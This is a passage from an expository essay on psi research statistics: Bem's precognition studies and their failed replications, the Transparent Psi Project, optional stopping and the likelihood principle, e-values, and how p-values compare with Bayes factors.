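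However, a better prior for the effect size can't correct problems in the data. The figure of 13,669 comes from comparing psi with pure chance. If flexible analysis produced the surplus, both hypotheses are wrong, as they were in Jaynes's example of Mrs. Stewart.

### Combining nine experiments

Multiplying the nine Bayes factors also assumes that the effect in each experiment is a separate draw from the prior, so a small effect in Experiment 1 gives no reason to expect one in Experiment 2. If the true effect is about the same in every experiment, this assumption wastes information.

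Suppose four experiments with 100 people each measure a true effect of 0.2. In one simulated example, multiplying the four default Bayes factors gives odds of about 11 to 1 against an effect, but pooling the same 400 people gives odds of 54 to 1 in favour of an effect. The results differ because each experiment alone was too imprecise to distinguish a small effect from zero, while the pooled data were precise enough to do so.

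Replication Index pooled Bem's experiments, applied the default test, and got a Bayes factor of about 139 million for psi. It used 1,170 participants, but the analyses of the nine experiments included only about 1,050. The correct number would give a Bayes factor closer to 15 million, which is still enormous. Replication Index concluded that p-values were not to blame for Bem's result, because a Bayesian who accepted the data would also have accepted psi.

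An intermediate answer comes from assuming one common effect within each type of material and counting Bem's failures as well as his successes, including the non-erotic pictures in Experiment 1, which he left out of his overall total. This calculation leaves out Experiments 5 to 7 because it is unclear which direction the effect should have taken. The Bayes factors for psi are then about 1.6 for erotic material, 3.2 for neutral material and 40 for other emotional material. A Bayes factor of 40 would be good evidence for an ordinary claim, but someone who starts at a million to one against psi would still be at 25,000 to one against.

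The published Bayes factors for the same experiments range from slightly against psi to many millions in its favour. The analysts disagreed about how large psi would be if it existed, whether it would be equally large in different tasks, and which results to count. New data could do more to settle whether psi exists than another analysis of the old data.

### The first replications

In 2012 Stuart Ritchie, Richard Wiseman and Christopher French published three attempts to repeat Bem's final recall experiment, with 50 people in each. Jeff Galak and colleagues published seven recall experiments the same year, with 3,289 people in total. Wagenmakers lists the effect sizes in *Bem is Back*.

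Ritchie and colleagues found effects of 0.02, −0.22 and −0.04 in three experiments. One experiment with 50 people would detect a true effect of 0.2 only about 40% of the time, so a single failure to detect it would have been weak evidence against it. The average of the three effects is −0.08, with a standard error of 0.08, so it is more than three standard errors below 0.2.

The experiments by Galak and colleagues are much stronger evidence. Their weighted average effect size is 0.004, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.04, which excludes anything close to Bem's average of 0.22.

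Wagenmakers lists 17 replications published after Bem's paper, including these ten. He judged by eye that they showed no effect, and the average effect, weighted by number of participants, is indeed close to zero, at −0.002. One online experiment by Galak and colleagues included 2,469 of the 3,823 participants, but leaving it out changes the average only to 0.005.

### Ninety experiments

In 2014 Bem, Patrizio Tressoldi, Thomas Rabeyron and Michael Duggan circulated a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of many studies), also titled *Feeling the future*. It covered 90 experiments from 33 laboratories in 14 countries. The p-value was 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the Bayes factor for psi was 7.4 × 10⁹. In the published version, which had 12,406 participants, the Bayes factor was 5.1 × 10⁹.

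The average effect across the 90 experiments was 0.09, less than half of what Bem had originally found. In the independent replications it was 0.06, with a Bayes factor of 3,853. Bem and his co-authors also used p-curve, a method that estimates the true effect from the significant results alone. It gave 0.20, which they thought was close to Bem's original figure. But if 0.20 were the true effect in all 90 experiments, their average should be close to 0.20. Selective publication would raise the average, so it would not explain an average as low as 0.09.

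Wagenmakers objected that many of the experiments were older than the paper they supposedly replicated. Believers in psi had run almost all of the older ones, whereas the later studies, many of them by sceptics, found nothing. He also thought combining biased studies only makes the bias look more certain. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander looked at the list more closely in *The Control Group Is Out Of Control* (Slate Star Codex, 2014). He found that one "exact replication" dated from 2004, seven years before Bem's paper, and that Bem had counted his own original experiments as replications. Only seven studies were both peer-reviewed and, in Alexander's view, exact replications. Three found clearly positive effects, two found effects close to zero and two found clearly negative effects.

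Bem and his co-authors answered the charge of hidden analyses by saying that Bem had analysed each experiment in two to four ways and had reported that the conclusions agreed. This weakens the suspicion that he chose a convenient statistical test, but not the suspicion that he chose which pictures, people or sessions to emphasise.

The Bayes factor of several billion shows that something other than chance was at work. Alexander argued that the cause could be poor experimental technique, which neither repetition nor a larger sample would correct.

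The results of other psi experiments can depend heavily on technique. *A Bayes factor meta-analysis of recent extrasensory perception experiments* (2013) found odds of about 6 billion to 1 in favour of psi in a collection of studies that parapsychologists had put together. Studies that used computers to randomize the targets had smaller effects than those that randomized them by hand. When the analysis excluded the hand-randomized studies and added some that the collection had omitted, the Bayes factor fell to 330 at most.

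### The Transparent Psi Project

Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, report that a panel of 15 proponents of psi and 14 opponents designed the next major test together and agreed on the method before data collection began. The test repeated Bem's Experiment 1 because it had shown the largest effect of his tasks in an earlier meta-analysis.

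Participants again made 36 guesses, half of them for erotic pictures, and the computer chose the side after each guess. The software sent the data to a public repository as they came in, so nobody could drop a bad session unnoticed. Experimenters had to film a practice session to show they could follow the instructions, and outside auditors checked the software and the records.

The panel also agreed that the researchers would run four tests at up to five planned points, the first at 37,836 erotic trials and the last at 136,080. The researchers would stop early only if all four tests supported the same conclusion.

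One test was frequentist and would support chance if the whole confidence interval for the hit rate lay below 51%, or psi if the whole interval lay above 50%. The other three were Bayesian and required a Bayes factor of at least 25 in either direction. Each used a different prior for what the hit rate would be if psi is real. The first prior treated all rates from 50% to 100% as equally likely, the second adapted the knowledge-based prior that Bem and colleagues had proposed in 2011, and the third came from Bem's result in Experiment 1.

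According to Psi Encyclopedia's *Transparent Psi Project*, ten laboratories tested 2,220 people between January 2020 and April 2022. The hit rate was 49.89%, and all four tests supported chance at the first planned stopping point, where the study ended. If the true rate had been 53.1%, the expected result would have been about 12 sigma above 50%.

With that hit rate, the Bayes factor in favour of chance is roughly 210 under the first prior, 70 under the knowledge-based prior and 180 under the prior from Bem's own data. The conclusion is the same under all three priors, whereas in 2011 the choice of prior had decided whether the evidence favoured psi.

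The result does not rule out a very weak effect, because the project's 99.5% confidence interval reaches about 50.6%. A true hit rate of 50.3%, for example, is compatible with it. Kekecs and colleagues said they were testing one prediction of the theory that bias alone explains the positive results in parapsychology, and that a single replication could not settle the question for the whole field.

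The failed replication also can't show on its own how Bem got his result. Replication Index's *Why the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology Should Retract Article* (2018) called for the journal to withdraw his paper, and a note added in 2023 treats the failed replication as indirect confirmation that Bem had used questionable practices. The way Bem ran and combined his studies is better evidence of that.

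### Later tests and replies

Believers have also failed to replicate Bem's findings. *Examining implicit beliefs in a replication attempt of a time-reversed priming task*, by the parapsychologists Marilyn Schlitz and Arnaud Delorme (2021), tested whether the experimenters' and participants' beliefs affected the results. *Feeling the future*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, records the outcome as a failure overall, though one of the hypotheses about beliefs was supported.

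Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues (2025), in *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol*, then ran three online versions of the Transparent Psi Project with 26,483 people. None found the effect that Bem had reported, but the second gave an odd result:

| Study | Erotic trials | Hit rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37,836 | 49.48% | 0.26 |
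| 2 | 127,000 | 49.65% | 0.14 |
| 3 | 217,800 | 50.07% | 0.11 |

After Study 1, the researchers noticed that people had scored slightly below chance. They preregistered a larger study to see whether this would happen again, and it did, with a p-value of 0.013. If they had stopped there, they could have reported a new psychic effect, confirmed by a preregistered experiment. The effect disappeared in Study 3. They had also run the experiment with a random number generator in place of the participants, and found no sign of a fault in the procedure.

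A false positive is the most likely explanation. With so many trials, a p-value of 0.013 is not evidence against chance under most of the priors in this dispute. If every hit rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely under the alternative, the Study 2 data favour chance by about 13 to 1. A two-sided version of the knowledge-based prior favours chance by about 4 to 1. An alternative that allowed only tiny departures from 50% could still fit the data better than chance does.

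Tressoldi, a co-author of the Transparent Psi Project's report, offered a different explanation for the project's failure. According to Psi Encyclopedia, he argues that experimenters should use selected participants in unusual states of consciousness, because earlier meta-analyses suggest that these conditions produce stronger effects. That could be true of psi in general, but it does not explain the failure to replicate Bem's experiment, since Bem reported success with ordinary students in an ordinary state of mind.

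### A control group for science

Two years before Bem's paper appeared, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed parapsychology's long run of significant results in *Frequentist Statistics are Frequently Subjective*. He accepted parapsychologists' claim that they followed the same rules as other scientists, and argued that those rules must therefore be weak enough to sustain a field "in the complete absence of any subject matter".

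Allan Crossman developed the idea in *Parapsychology* (2009), calling the field a control group for science. In a drug trial, some patients get a placebo, and their recovery rate shows how many people would have recovered without the drug. If psi does not exist, parapsychologists are in effect testing a placebo. Their success rate shows how often publication bias, mistakes and flexible analysis produce a positive result when there is nothing to find.

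Bem's paper suggests how high that rate might be. He cites 24 experiments on "presentiment", in which people's bodies supposedly react to an emotional picture a few seconds before it appears. About half were significant, when chance should produce no more than about 5%.

Crossman's argument assumes that the null hypothesis is always true, so it can't also serve as evidence against psi. If some of the effects are genuine, the success rate overstates the error. The failed replications provide some independent support for the assumption, although the largest of them tested only one of Bem's tasks.

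It also depends on parapsychologists behaving like other scientists. A commenter on Crossman's essay objected that parapsychologists have to show that their subject exists, whereas biologists can take life for granted. This might make parapsychologists keener to find positive results. They also tend to believe in psi before they start, and the joint experiments by Schlitz and the sceptic Wiseman suggested that an experimenter's beliefs can matter. But constant criticism has made parapsychologists careful in some respects. Kekecs and colleagues point out that the *European Journal of Parapsychology* used an early form of preregistration in the 1970s. The field could therefore be more or less prone to error than psychology.

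Even a perfect control group would not reveal how many findings in other fields are false, because that also depends on how many of their hypotheses are true. Suppose that the usual methods give a significant result in 50% of studies of effects that don't exist, as with presentiment, and in 90% of studies of real effects:

| Hypotheses that are true | Studies that are significant | Significant findings that are true |
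|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0% |
| 10% | 54% | 17% |
| 50% | 70% | 64% |
| 90% | 86% | 94% |

If people only counted significant results, a field with 10% true hypotheses would look almost the same as a field with none. Researchers could use the same poor methods and still be right most of the time if 90% of their field's hypotheses were true.

Replications are a better way to tell psychology and parapsychology apart. In a field with no real effects, a strict replication should give a significant result in the original direction only about 2.5% of the time. In the SCORE project, 49% of psychology papers replicated, so psychology's base rate of real effects seems to be higher than parapsychology's.

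In *Why I'm not participating in the Transparent Psi Project*, Gelman gave another reason for doubting the comparison. He declined an invitation from Zoltan Kekecs, the project's leader, partly because ESP is one of the few things psychologists study whose effect "really could be zero". He argued that standing in an unusual pose for two minutes must have some effect on a person, but that the effect may be positive in one group and negative in another. To study such effects, psychologists need better measurements and theories, which preregistration doesn't provide.

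Kekecs replied that psi was useful precisely because its effect might be zero. In most of psychology, nobody can tell how much of a positive literature comes from bias and how much from small real effects. If psi is unreal, its literature shows bias "in its purest form". Both points are reasonable, since parapsychology can show how easily researchers find an effect that isn't there, but not how often they get the size or direction of a real effect wrong.

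Parapsychologists can reply to the control-group argument that critics who trust these methods in the rest of psychology should also accept them when the results favour psi. In their meta-analysis, Bem and his co-authors proposed judging by whether independent investigators could replicate the original experiments, which is a fair test. The experiments that sceptics and believers have since tested most strictly have not replicated.

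The parapsychologist Dean Radin doubts that this kind of test is suitable. In comments quoted in Psi Encyclopedia, he argues that strict preregistration and detailed recording assume that observing a system does not affect it, and that this assumption works poorly for subtle psychological effects. If he is right, the controls that would persuade a sceptic might also prevent psi from appearing. But a real effect that appears only under loose controls would look the same as one created by those controls. To tell them apart, Radin would need to specify conditions under which psi should still appear despite controls that rule out ordinary errors.

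## Should the plan for stopping an experiment change what its data mean?

The researchers on the Transparent Psi Project decided in advance when they could stop collecting data. Frequentists think a plan like this affects what the results mean, while many Bayesians think it makes no difference. They disagree even about an experiment as simple as six coin tosses.

### Six tosses and two p-values

Yudkowsky's *Frequentist Statistics are Frequently Subjective* uses an example from Steven Goodman. Somebody tosses a coin that may favour tails and gets five tails, then a head.

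If the plan was to toss six times, the results at least this extreme are those with five or six tails. Of the 64 possible sequences, six have exactly five tails and one has six, so

$$p = \frac{6+1}{64} = \frac{7}{64} = 10.9\%$$

If the plan was to keep tossing until the first head, the results at least this extreme are those with five or more tails before the head. This happens whenever the first five tosses are all tails, so

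$$p = \left(\tfrac12\right)^5 = \frac{1}{32} = 3.1\%$$

The tosses are significant at the 0.05 level if the experimenter planned to stop at the first head, but not if the experimenter planned to toss six times.

The likelihoods don't depend on the plan. If the coin lands tails with probability t, the probability of TTTTTH is t⁵(1 − t) in both cases. For a coin that lands tails 75% of the time, compared with a fair one, the likelihood ratio is

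$$\frac{0.75^5\times 0.25}{0.5^5\times 0.5} = 3.8$$

A report that gives only the number of tails doesn't change this. There are six ways to get five tails in six tosses, but the factor of six multiplies both likelihoods and cancels.

*Eliezer's example on Bayesian statistics is wr… oops!*, a 2023 post, began as an attempt to prove Yudkowsky wrong. The observed sequence, TTTTTH, has the same probability whether the experimenter planned to toss the coin six times or to stop at the first head. The plan had seemed to matter because a fair coin has only a 1 in 32 chance of reaching a sixth toss under the second plan. But that figure, like the fact that HTHTHT is possible only under the first plan, concerns sequences that did not occur.

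Real experiments can produce much larger differences. Yudkowsky cites a medical trial for which different analyses gave p-values of 0.001, 0.051, 0.083, 0.28 and 0.62, depending on which results they counted as equally extreme.

### The likelihood principle

According to the likelihood principle, all the evidence that an experiment provides about an unknown quantity is in the likelihood function, which gives the probability of the observed data for each possible value of that quantity. If two experiments give proportional likelihood functions, they provide the same evidence. Berger and Wolpert defend the principle at length in *The Likelihood Principle* (1988). Their main argument comes from the statistician Allan Birnbaum, who derived the principle in 1962 from two assumptions that most frequentists find reasonable.

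One principle is that only the experiment that took place matters. If a coin toss decides that a sample goes to a laboratory in New York rather than one in California, the accuracy of the California laboratory should not affect how the result is interpreted. The other principle is that information unrelated to the unknown quantity can't change the evidence about it.

Suppose the toss of an ordinary coin decides which plan to use for the suspect coin, and the suspect coin then gives TTTTTH. Both plans were equally likely to produce this sequence, whatever the suspect coin's bias. Learning which plan was used therefore tells us nothing about the bias, so the evidence must be the same under both. Because only the experiment that took place matters, the evidence would also be the same if the experimenter had chosen that plan without tossing a coin. The two p-values, 10.9% and 3.1%, therefore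 can't both measure the evidence.

Birnbaum himself later came close to rejecting the principle. It applies only if the statistical model is right, and even then the stopping plan can matter indirectly. If an experimenter stopped because of something not in the data, the decision to stop may be informative.

Edwards, Lindman and Savage saw nothing wrong with a researcher gathering data until the results settle the question either way, or until time, money or patience runs out. *Who is allowed to cheat* (2013) points out that they applied this even to stopping rules that are certain to be met eventually. Berger and Wolpert add that a frequentist can't properly analyse the data of an experimenter who forgot to record the stopping rule and then died.

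### The frequentist answer

Frequentists reply that the plan changes how often the procedure misleads. Mayo, in *Error statistics doesn’t blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)* (2025), defines a sequential trial's actual significance level as the probability of reaching nominal significance at any point before the trial stops. This probability grows with every look at the data. *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* compares a frequentist who ignores the stopping rule to someone who makes up data.

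Yudkowsky, who was arguing for the Bayesian side, ran a simulation that shows how serious the danger is. The program tossed a fair coin up to 500 times and checked after every toss whether it could stop and declare the coin biased. The likelihood ratios compare a coin biased to 55% with a fair one:

| Stop and declare the coin biased when | Runs that wrongly did so |
|---|---|
| The p-value is below 0.05 | 30% |
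| The p-value is below 0.01 | 9% |
| The likelihood ratio reaches 20 to 1 | 3.2% |
| The likelihood ratio reaches 100 to 1 | 0.3% |

With no limit on the number of tosses, the experimenter would be certain to reach any significance level eventually. Rouder (2014), in *Optional stopping*, simulated experimenters who added observations until the p-value fell below 0.05, up to a limit of 25. Even with that low limit, 11.5% of them got a false positive.

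The comparison in the table is a little unfair to p-values, because a ratio of 20 to 1 is a much stricter requirement than a p-value below 0.05. Reaching that ratio takes 68 heads in 100 tosses, which is 3.6 sigma above expectation, or 278 heads in 500 tosses, which is 2.5 sigma above. The stricter threshold explains only part of the difference. The likelihood ratio is also subject to a limit that does not apply to the p-value, however long the experiment continues.

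### Why a Bayes factor seldom misleads by much

Suppose the null hypothesis is fully specified, such as a hit rate of exactly 50%, and the experimenter will stop when the Bayes factor against it reaches k. Imagine a list of every sequence of results at which the Bayes factor reaches k for the first time. Each sequence s on the list is at least k times as probable under the alternative as under the null hypothesis. Adding up the list gives

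$$P(\text{ever reaching } k \mid \text{null}) = \sum_s P(s\mid\text{null}) \le \frac1k\sum_s P(s\mid\text{alternative}) \le \frac1k$$

The last step holds because an experiment can reach k for the first time only once, so the sequences are mutually exclusive and their probabilities add up to at most 1.

For a Bayes factor of 20, the bound is 5%. Yudkowsky's figure was lower mainly because the runs ended after 500 tosses. The alternative can be one hit rate or an average over many, but the experimenter must fix it beforehand. Someone who picks the best-fitting hit rate after each toss gets a ratio of 20 to 1 whenever the score is about 2.45 sigma from expectation, which is certain to happen eventually if the tosses continue.

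Leonard Savage gave an example in a discussion printed in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage and colleagues, 1962). An urn holds either three red balls and one black, or three black and one red. The experimenter draws balls, putting each one back, and hopes to show that the urn is mostly red. Each red ball triples the likelihood ratio for mostly red and each black ball divides it by three, so the ratio passes 10 to 1 once there are three more reds than blacks. If the urn is mostly black, the probability that this ever happens is 1/27, however long the experimenter keeps drawing.

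Savage was answering the medical statistician Peter Armitage, who agreed that likelihood ratios don't depend on the stopping rule but thought this counted against them. Armitage said that if someone deliberately stopped when the data had moved far enough from a hypothesis, "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that."

George Barnard, who had taught Savage in 1952 to ignore stopping rules, later argued that they matter when testing one hypothesis with no stated alternative. He still thought them irrelevant for choosing between specified hypotheses. His example was a person who wants to demonstrate extrasensory perception (ESP) and keeps testing until the result is significant at one in ten thousand. If this took a long time, Barnard would regard the result as very weak evidence. Savage replied that the alternatives in such a test are clear enough, since ESP should raise the score, probably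 by very little. Savage had the better argument on this example, because a Bayes factor for a small effect already takes account of the number of guesses.

### Where the protection ends

The 1/k bound can fail when the null hypothesis covers many possibilities. Savage admitted this for a test of whether a quantity is positive or negative. If the true value is very slightly negative, a determined experimenter is almost sure to convince a Bayesian that it is positive. Savage's defence was that this Bayesian had started out confident that the value was not close to zero.

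That defence is consistent, but it won't reassure people who test drugs, because a drug that does nothing is the case they worry about. In *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, Sokolova and Sokolov (2026) simulated trials with 20 looks at the data. In one version, a trial counted as a success once the posterior probability that the treatment was better exceeded 97.5%. When the treatment had no effect, about 13.5% of trials still counted as successes. The bound doesn't apply here, because the analysis compared "better" with "worse" and gave no separate probability to "exactly the same". If it did apply, the error rate would be below 3%, since a probability of 97.5% means odds of 39 to 1. Reducing the error rate to 2.5% required a threshold of about 99.8%.

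Stopping early also biases simple estimates. In an example from Berger and Wolpert, an experimenter tosses a coin once, stops if it lands heads, and otherwise tosses it once more. With a fair coin, the share of heads is 100% half the time, 50% a quarter of the time and zero a quarter of the time, which averages 62.5%. Berger and Wolpert are not troubled by this, because they consider bias a poor criterion for judging estimates. Pooling the tosses from many such experiments would give 50%, because the longer experiments would count for more. But averaging the published percentages would overestimate the chance of heads by 12.5 percentage points.

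### Rouder against de Heide and Grünwald

Rouder argued that we should judge a Bayesian method by whether its odds are accurate, rather than by its error rates. When the method gives odds of 10 to 1, the favoured hypothesis should be true ten times as often as the other. To check this, he simulated 20,000 experiments with no effect and 20,000 with an effect of 0.4 standard deviations. Among those with posterior odds of about 3.5 to 1 in favour of the null hypothesis, 3,072 came from the null hypothesis and 858 from the alternative, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. The odds were still accurate when he let the experiments stop as soon as the odds reached 10 to 1 in either direction.

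An example with a thousand fair coins and a thousand coins that land heads 55% of the time shows why. If experimenters toss each coin until the likelihood ratio favors bias by 20 to 1, however long that takes, all the biased coins will eventually reach that ratio, and so will about 50 of the fair ones. About 20 biased coins therefore reach it for every fair one, as the ratio implies.

De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, accepted these simulations but objected that Rouder had drawn the true effects from the same prior that the analysis used. Doing so is reasonable for someone who believes the prior, but psychologists mostly use default priors, which few people believe. In one of the paper's examples, a default prior implies a probability of more than 1 in 20 that a new fertilizer will make two-metre corn grow to eight metres or more. De Heide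 and Grünwald also asked several Bayesians whether they would bet according to a standard prior for coins, and most said no.

When they fixed the true effect at one plausible size, the posterior odds were slightly inaccurate with a fixed sample and much less accurate with optional stopping. The coin guesser shows how this can happen. Suppose the experimenter treats every hit rate as equally likely under the alternative and stops at a Bayes factor of 10. Seven hits in a row give a Bayes factor of 16, which ends the experiment. But if people with this ability have a hit rate of 55%, seven hits in a row are only 1.1⁷, or 1.9, times as probable for them as for someone guessing at chance. The same prior can also understate the evidence, as it did for 60 hits in 100, but stopping at a high Bayes factor selects the cases where the prior overstates the evidence.

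Some default priors even depend on the stopping plan. For the sequence TTTTTH, Jeffreys's general rule gives one prior if the plan was to toss six times and another if it was to toss until the first head. The estimated probability of heads is 21% with the first prior and 15% with the second. A Bayesian who uses this rule therefore violates the likelihood principle.

The two papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest, and the reply was published under a milder title, *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2020). Rouder is right about people who believe their priors, but De Heide and Grünwald are right that readers should not take the odds from most published Bayes factors literally after optional stopping. Their criticism does not affect the 1/k bound when the null hypothesis is fully specified, because the bound then holds for any prior on the alternative.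 When the null hypothesis contains unknown quantities, the bound holds only in special cases, including Jeffreys's version of the t-test.

### Planned looks

Frequentists have had their own methods for looking at data early since the 1940s, when Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test. The experimenter updates a likelihood ratio after every observation and stops when it crosses an upper or a lower limit. For a test of a 55% hit rate with 80% power and a 5% false positive rate, the limits are about 0.80/0.05 = 16 and 0.20/0.95 = 0.21. By Wald's formulas, the test takes about 380 guesses on average if the ability is real and about 270 if it isn't. A fixed plan with the same error rates takes just over 600.

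Clinical trials more often use group-sequential designs, in which a committee looks at the results at a few planned points. Each look uses up part of the permitted false positive rate. With five equally spaced looks and an overall level of 0.05, one common design requires a p-value below about 0.016 at every look. Another starts with an extremely strict threshold and relaxes it to about 0.041 by the last look. These designs let researchers stop a trial early without inflating the false positive rate, as long as they follow the agreed schedule.

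### Betting against the null hypothesis

An e-value does not require a stopping plan set in advance. It is a number, calculated from the data, that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026) explain it in *E-values as statistical evidence* as the money held by someone who started with $1 and bet against the null hypothesis at fair odds.

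Suppose the bettor decides beforehand to stake half of the current money on tails at every toss. A tail multiplies the money by 1.5 and a head multiplies it by 0.5. If the coin is fair, these factors average to 1, so the bettor can't expect to gain. With TTTTTH, the $1 grows to $1.50, $2.25, $3.38, $5.06 and $7.59, then falls to $3.80 when the head appears. This is the likelihood ratio of 3.8 again, because each toss multiplies the money by the same factor as it multiplies the likelihood ratio of a coin that lands tails 75% of the time to a fair coin.

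The probability of ever turning $1 into $20 by betting against a true null hypothesis is at most 1 in 20, by a theorem Jean Ville published in 1939. An experimenter can therefore check the results after every toss, stop at any time, and reject the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level if the money has reached $20. Dividing 1 by the highest dollar amount reached also gives a p-value that is valid under any stopping plan. For TTTTTH, this p-value is 1/7.59, or 13%.

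This freedom costs power. Six tails in a row would be significant in an experiment with six planned tosses, with a p-value of 1/64, but the bettor would have only $11.39. Sokolova and Sokolov measured the cost in their simulated trials, with all three methods set up to keep the false positive rate within 2.5%:

| Method, with 20 planned looks | Power |
|---|---|
| Group-sequential design | 86.1% |
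| E-values | 72.3% |
| Posterior probability with the stricter threshold | 68.8% |

E-values had more power than the group-sequential design when the data were monitored continuously instead of being checked 20 times. They also suit trials with unpredictable schedules. One international trial of pneumonia treatments began enrolling COVID-19 patients within two days of the pandemic declaration, and the course of the pandemic then determined when researchers analysed the data.

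E-values differ from Bayes factors when the null hypothesis covers many possibilities. The bettor then plays a separate game against each one and counts only the lowest winnings, which preserves the guarantee. An e-value also doesn't need a believable alternative. Chugg and colleagues describe a test of random number generators that tries to compress their output with the program zip. If zip shortens the output by ten bits, the e-value is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, even though nobody thinks zip describes how the numbers were generated. A low e-value doesn't necessarily support the null hypothesis, because a bettor who never stakes anything keeps $1 whatever happens.

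### Does this settle the argument?

Research on e-values has grown quickly. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of the past decade's statistical reforms, calls the theory of e-values the most technically novel development of that period. It lists uses in online experiments and in meta-analyses that researchers update as new trials finish, and it also lists a 2025 monograph by Aaditya Ramdas and Ruodu Wang. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that methods already used to change clinical trials midway are formally equivalent to tests with e-values. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) uses e-values to check forecasts as new data arrive.

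Particle physicists have hardly used e-values. Grosso and colleagues point out that e-values correct for looking repeatedly over time, but not for looking in many places. The average of several e-values is itself an e-value, so a physicist who searches 100 masses can average the results. But if 99 of the e-values are close to zero, the remaining one must be 2,000 to bring the average to 20.

No formula accounts for how checking the results affects the experimenter, either. *Experimenter evidence unmasking as a confound in optional stopping* raises the concern that people who check the results as they go are no longer blind to them and could treat later participants differently. Any resulting bias would enter the e-value as if it were evidence.

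For a psi experiment with perfectly random targets and an alternative fixed beforehand, the practical dispute is nearly over, because the same number is both a Bayes factor and an e-value. A Bayesian can multiply prior odds by it, a frequentist can reject chance when it reaches 20, and neither needs to know why the experimenter stopped. When the null hypothesis contains unknown quantities, the Bayes factor and the e-value can differ, and researchers have to choose between a guaranteed error rate and odds that depend on a prior. Sokolova and Sokolov report that draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration in January 2026 would allow trials to justify their success criteria in either way.

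A frequentist who commits to a schedule gains power, and so has good reason to say that the plan matters. Someone who accepts the likelihood principle can agree that the schedule made the experiment more efficient, but must still deny that it changed what the data mean. Researchers who report an ordinary p-value need to report the stopping plan too. Readers don't need the plan to interpret a likelihood ratio for two specified hypotheses, provided that the report includes all the data.

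## Does Bayesian inference protect better against self-deception?

A frequentist can report a significant result without asking whether an effect of that size is believable, but a Bayesian has to consider this in order to state a prior. Stating the prior also gives other people something specific to object to.

Gelman's favourite example is a study of about 3,000 parents. The share of daughters was 8 percentage points higher among parents rated very attractive than among the others, with a standard error of 3 points, so the difference was significant. But the sex ratio at birth varies so little between groups that even a true difference of 1 point would be implausible. A normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.3 points expresses this. The Bayesian estimate is then the observed difference multiplied by

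$$\frac{0.3^2}{0.3^2+3^2}=0.01$$

The estimated difference shrinks from 8 points to 0.08, because the study was far too noisy to add much to what demographers already knew. A frequentist could have found the same weakness by calculating power, which is barely above 5% for a true difference of 0.3 points. However, a significance test can be run without calculating power.

### How weak is a p-value of 0.05?

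Bayesians also argue that results just under 0.05 are weaker than they look. Sellke, Bayarri and Berger (2001), in *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses*, worked out how strong they can be. If the null hypothesis is true, all p-values from 0 to 1 are equally likely, so their distribution is a flat line of height 1. If there is an effect, small p-values become more common. Sellke and colleagues described this with curves of height ξp^(ξ−1), where ξ lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller for stronger effects. The height of the curve at the observed p-value is the Bayes factor against the null hypothesis. It is greatest when ξ = −1/ln p, which gives

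$$\text{Bayes factor against the null} \le \frac{1}{-e\,p\ln p}$$

For p = 0.05, the denominator is 0.407, so the Bayes factor is at most about 2.5.

| p-value | Highest Bayes factor against the null hypothesis | Lowest probability of the null hypothesis, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 29% |
| 0.01 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.005 | 14 | 7% |
| 0.001 | 53 | 2% |

The reason is that real effects don't often produce p-values near 0.05 either. Chance gives a p-value between 0.04 and 0.05 in 1% of experiments. An effect two standard errors from zero, about the size most likely to produce such a p-value, gives one in only 3.7%. An effect of four standard errors produces one about half as often as chance, because its p-value is usually much smaller.

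The bound assumes a precise null hypothesis, such as a hit rate of exactly 50%, and a p-value below 1/e, or about 0.37. It also assumes that the alternative concentrates the p-values near zero in a particular smooth way. Sellke and colleagues showed that the bound holds almost exactly for priors symmetrical about zero and highest there. It can fail for someone who predicts a specific effect. The coin guesser's 60 hits were 4.5 times as probable under the 55% alternative as under chance, which exceeds the bound of less than 4 for a p-value of 0.028. At a two-sided p-value of 0.05, an alternative chosen to match the data exactly could give a Bayes factor of 6.8.

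Frequentists can reach a similar conclusion without a prior. Sellke and colleagues also derived the 29% as a lower limit on the false positive rate among results with equally strong evidence. *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* presents the Bayes factor as a fully frequentist measure. Bayesians are therefore more likely to notice that a p-value of 0.05 is weak evidence, but frequentists can accept this too.

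### A hundred million random bits

With very large samples, a p-value and a Bayes factor can support opposite conclusions. The best-known example in psi research comes from the Princeton Engineering Anomalies Research laboratory (PEAR), where people tried to influence an electronic random event generator by thought. They recorded beforehand whether they would aim for more ones or more zeros, and each bit that matched their aim counted as a hit.

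In eight years the laboratory collected 104,490,000 bits, of which 52,263,471 were hits. That is 50.018%, or 18,471 more than half. The standard deviation under chance is √104,490,000/2 = 5,111, so the surplus is 3.614 sigma, with a two-sided p-value of about 0.0003.

The astronomer William Jefferys (not the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys) reanalysed data from this experiment in *Bayesian Analysis of Random Event Generator Data* (1990). He argued that p-values can grossly overstate such results, in this case by a factor of at least 20. The calibration bound gives a similar factor of about 22, since −e·p·ln p is about 0.0066 when p is 0.0003.

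An alternative that treats all hit rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely makes the experiment look even worse for psi. As with the coin guesser's 100 guesses, this alternative makes every possible score equally likely:

$$P(\text{data}\mid\text{any rate})=\frac{1}{104{,}490{,}001}=9.6\times10^{-9}$$

Under chance, the normal approximation gives

$$P(\text{data}\mid\text{chance})\approx\frac{1}{5111\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-3.614^2/2}=1.14\times10^{-7}$$

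Dividing the second number by the first gives a Bayes factor of about 12 in favour of chance. A frequentist would reject chance at the 0.001 level, while a Bayesian with this prior would become more confident that the result was due to chance.

Statisticians call this the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. For n bits and a result of z sigma, the Bayes factor in favour of chance is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi}}\;e^{-z^2/2}$$

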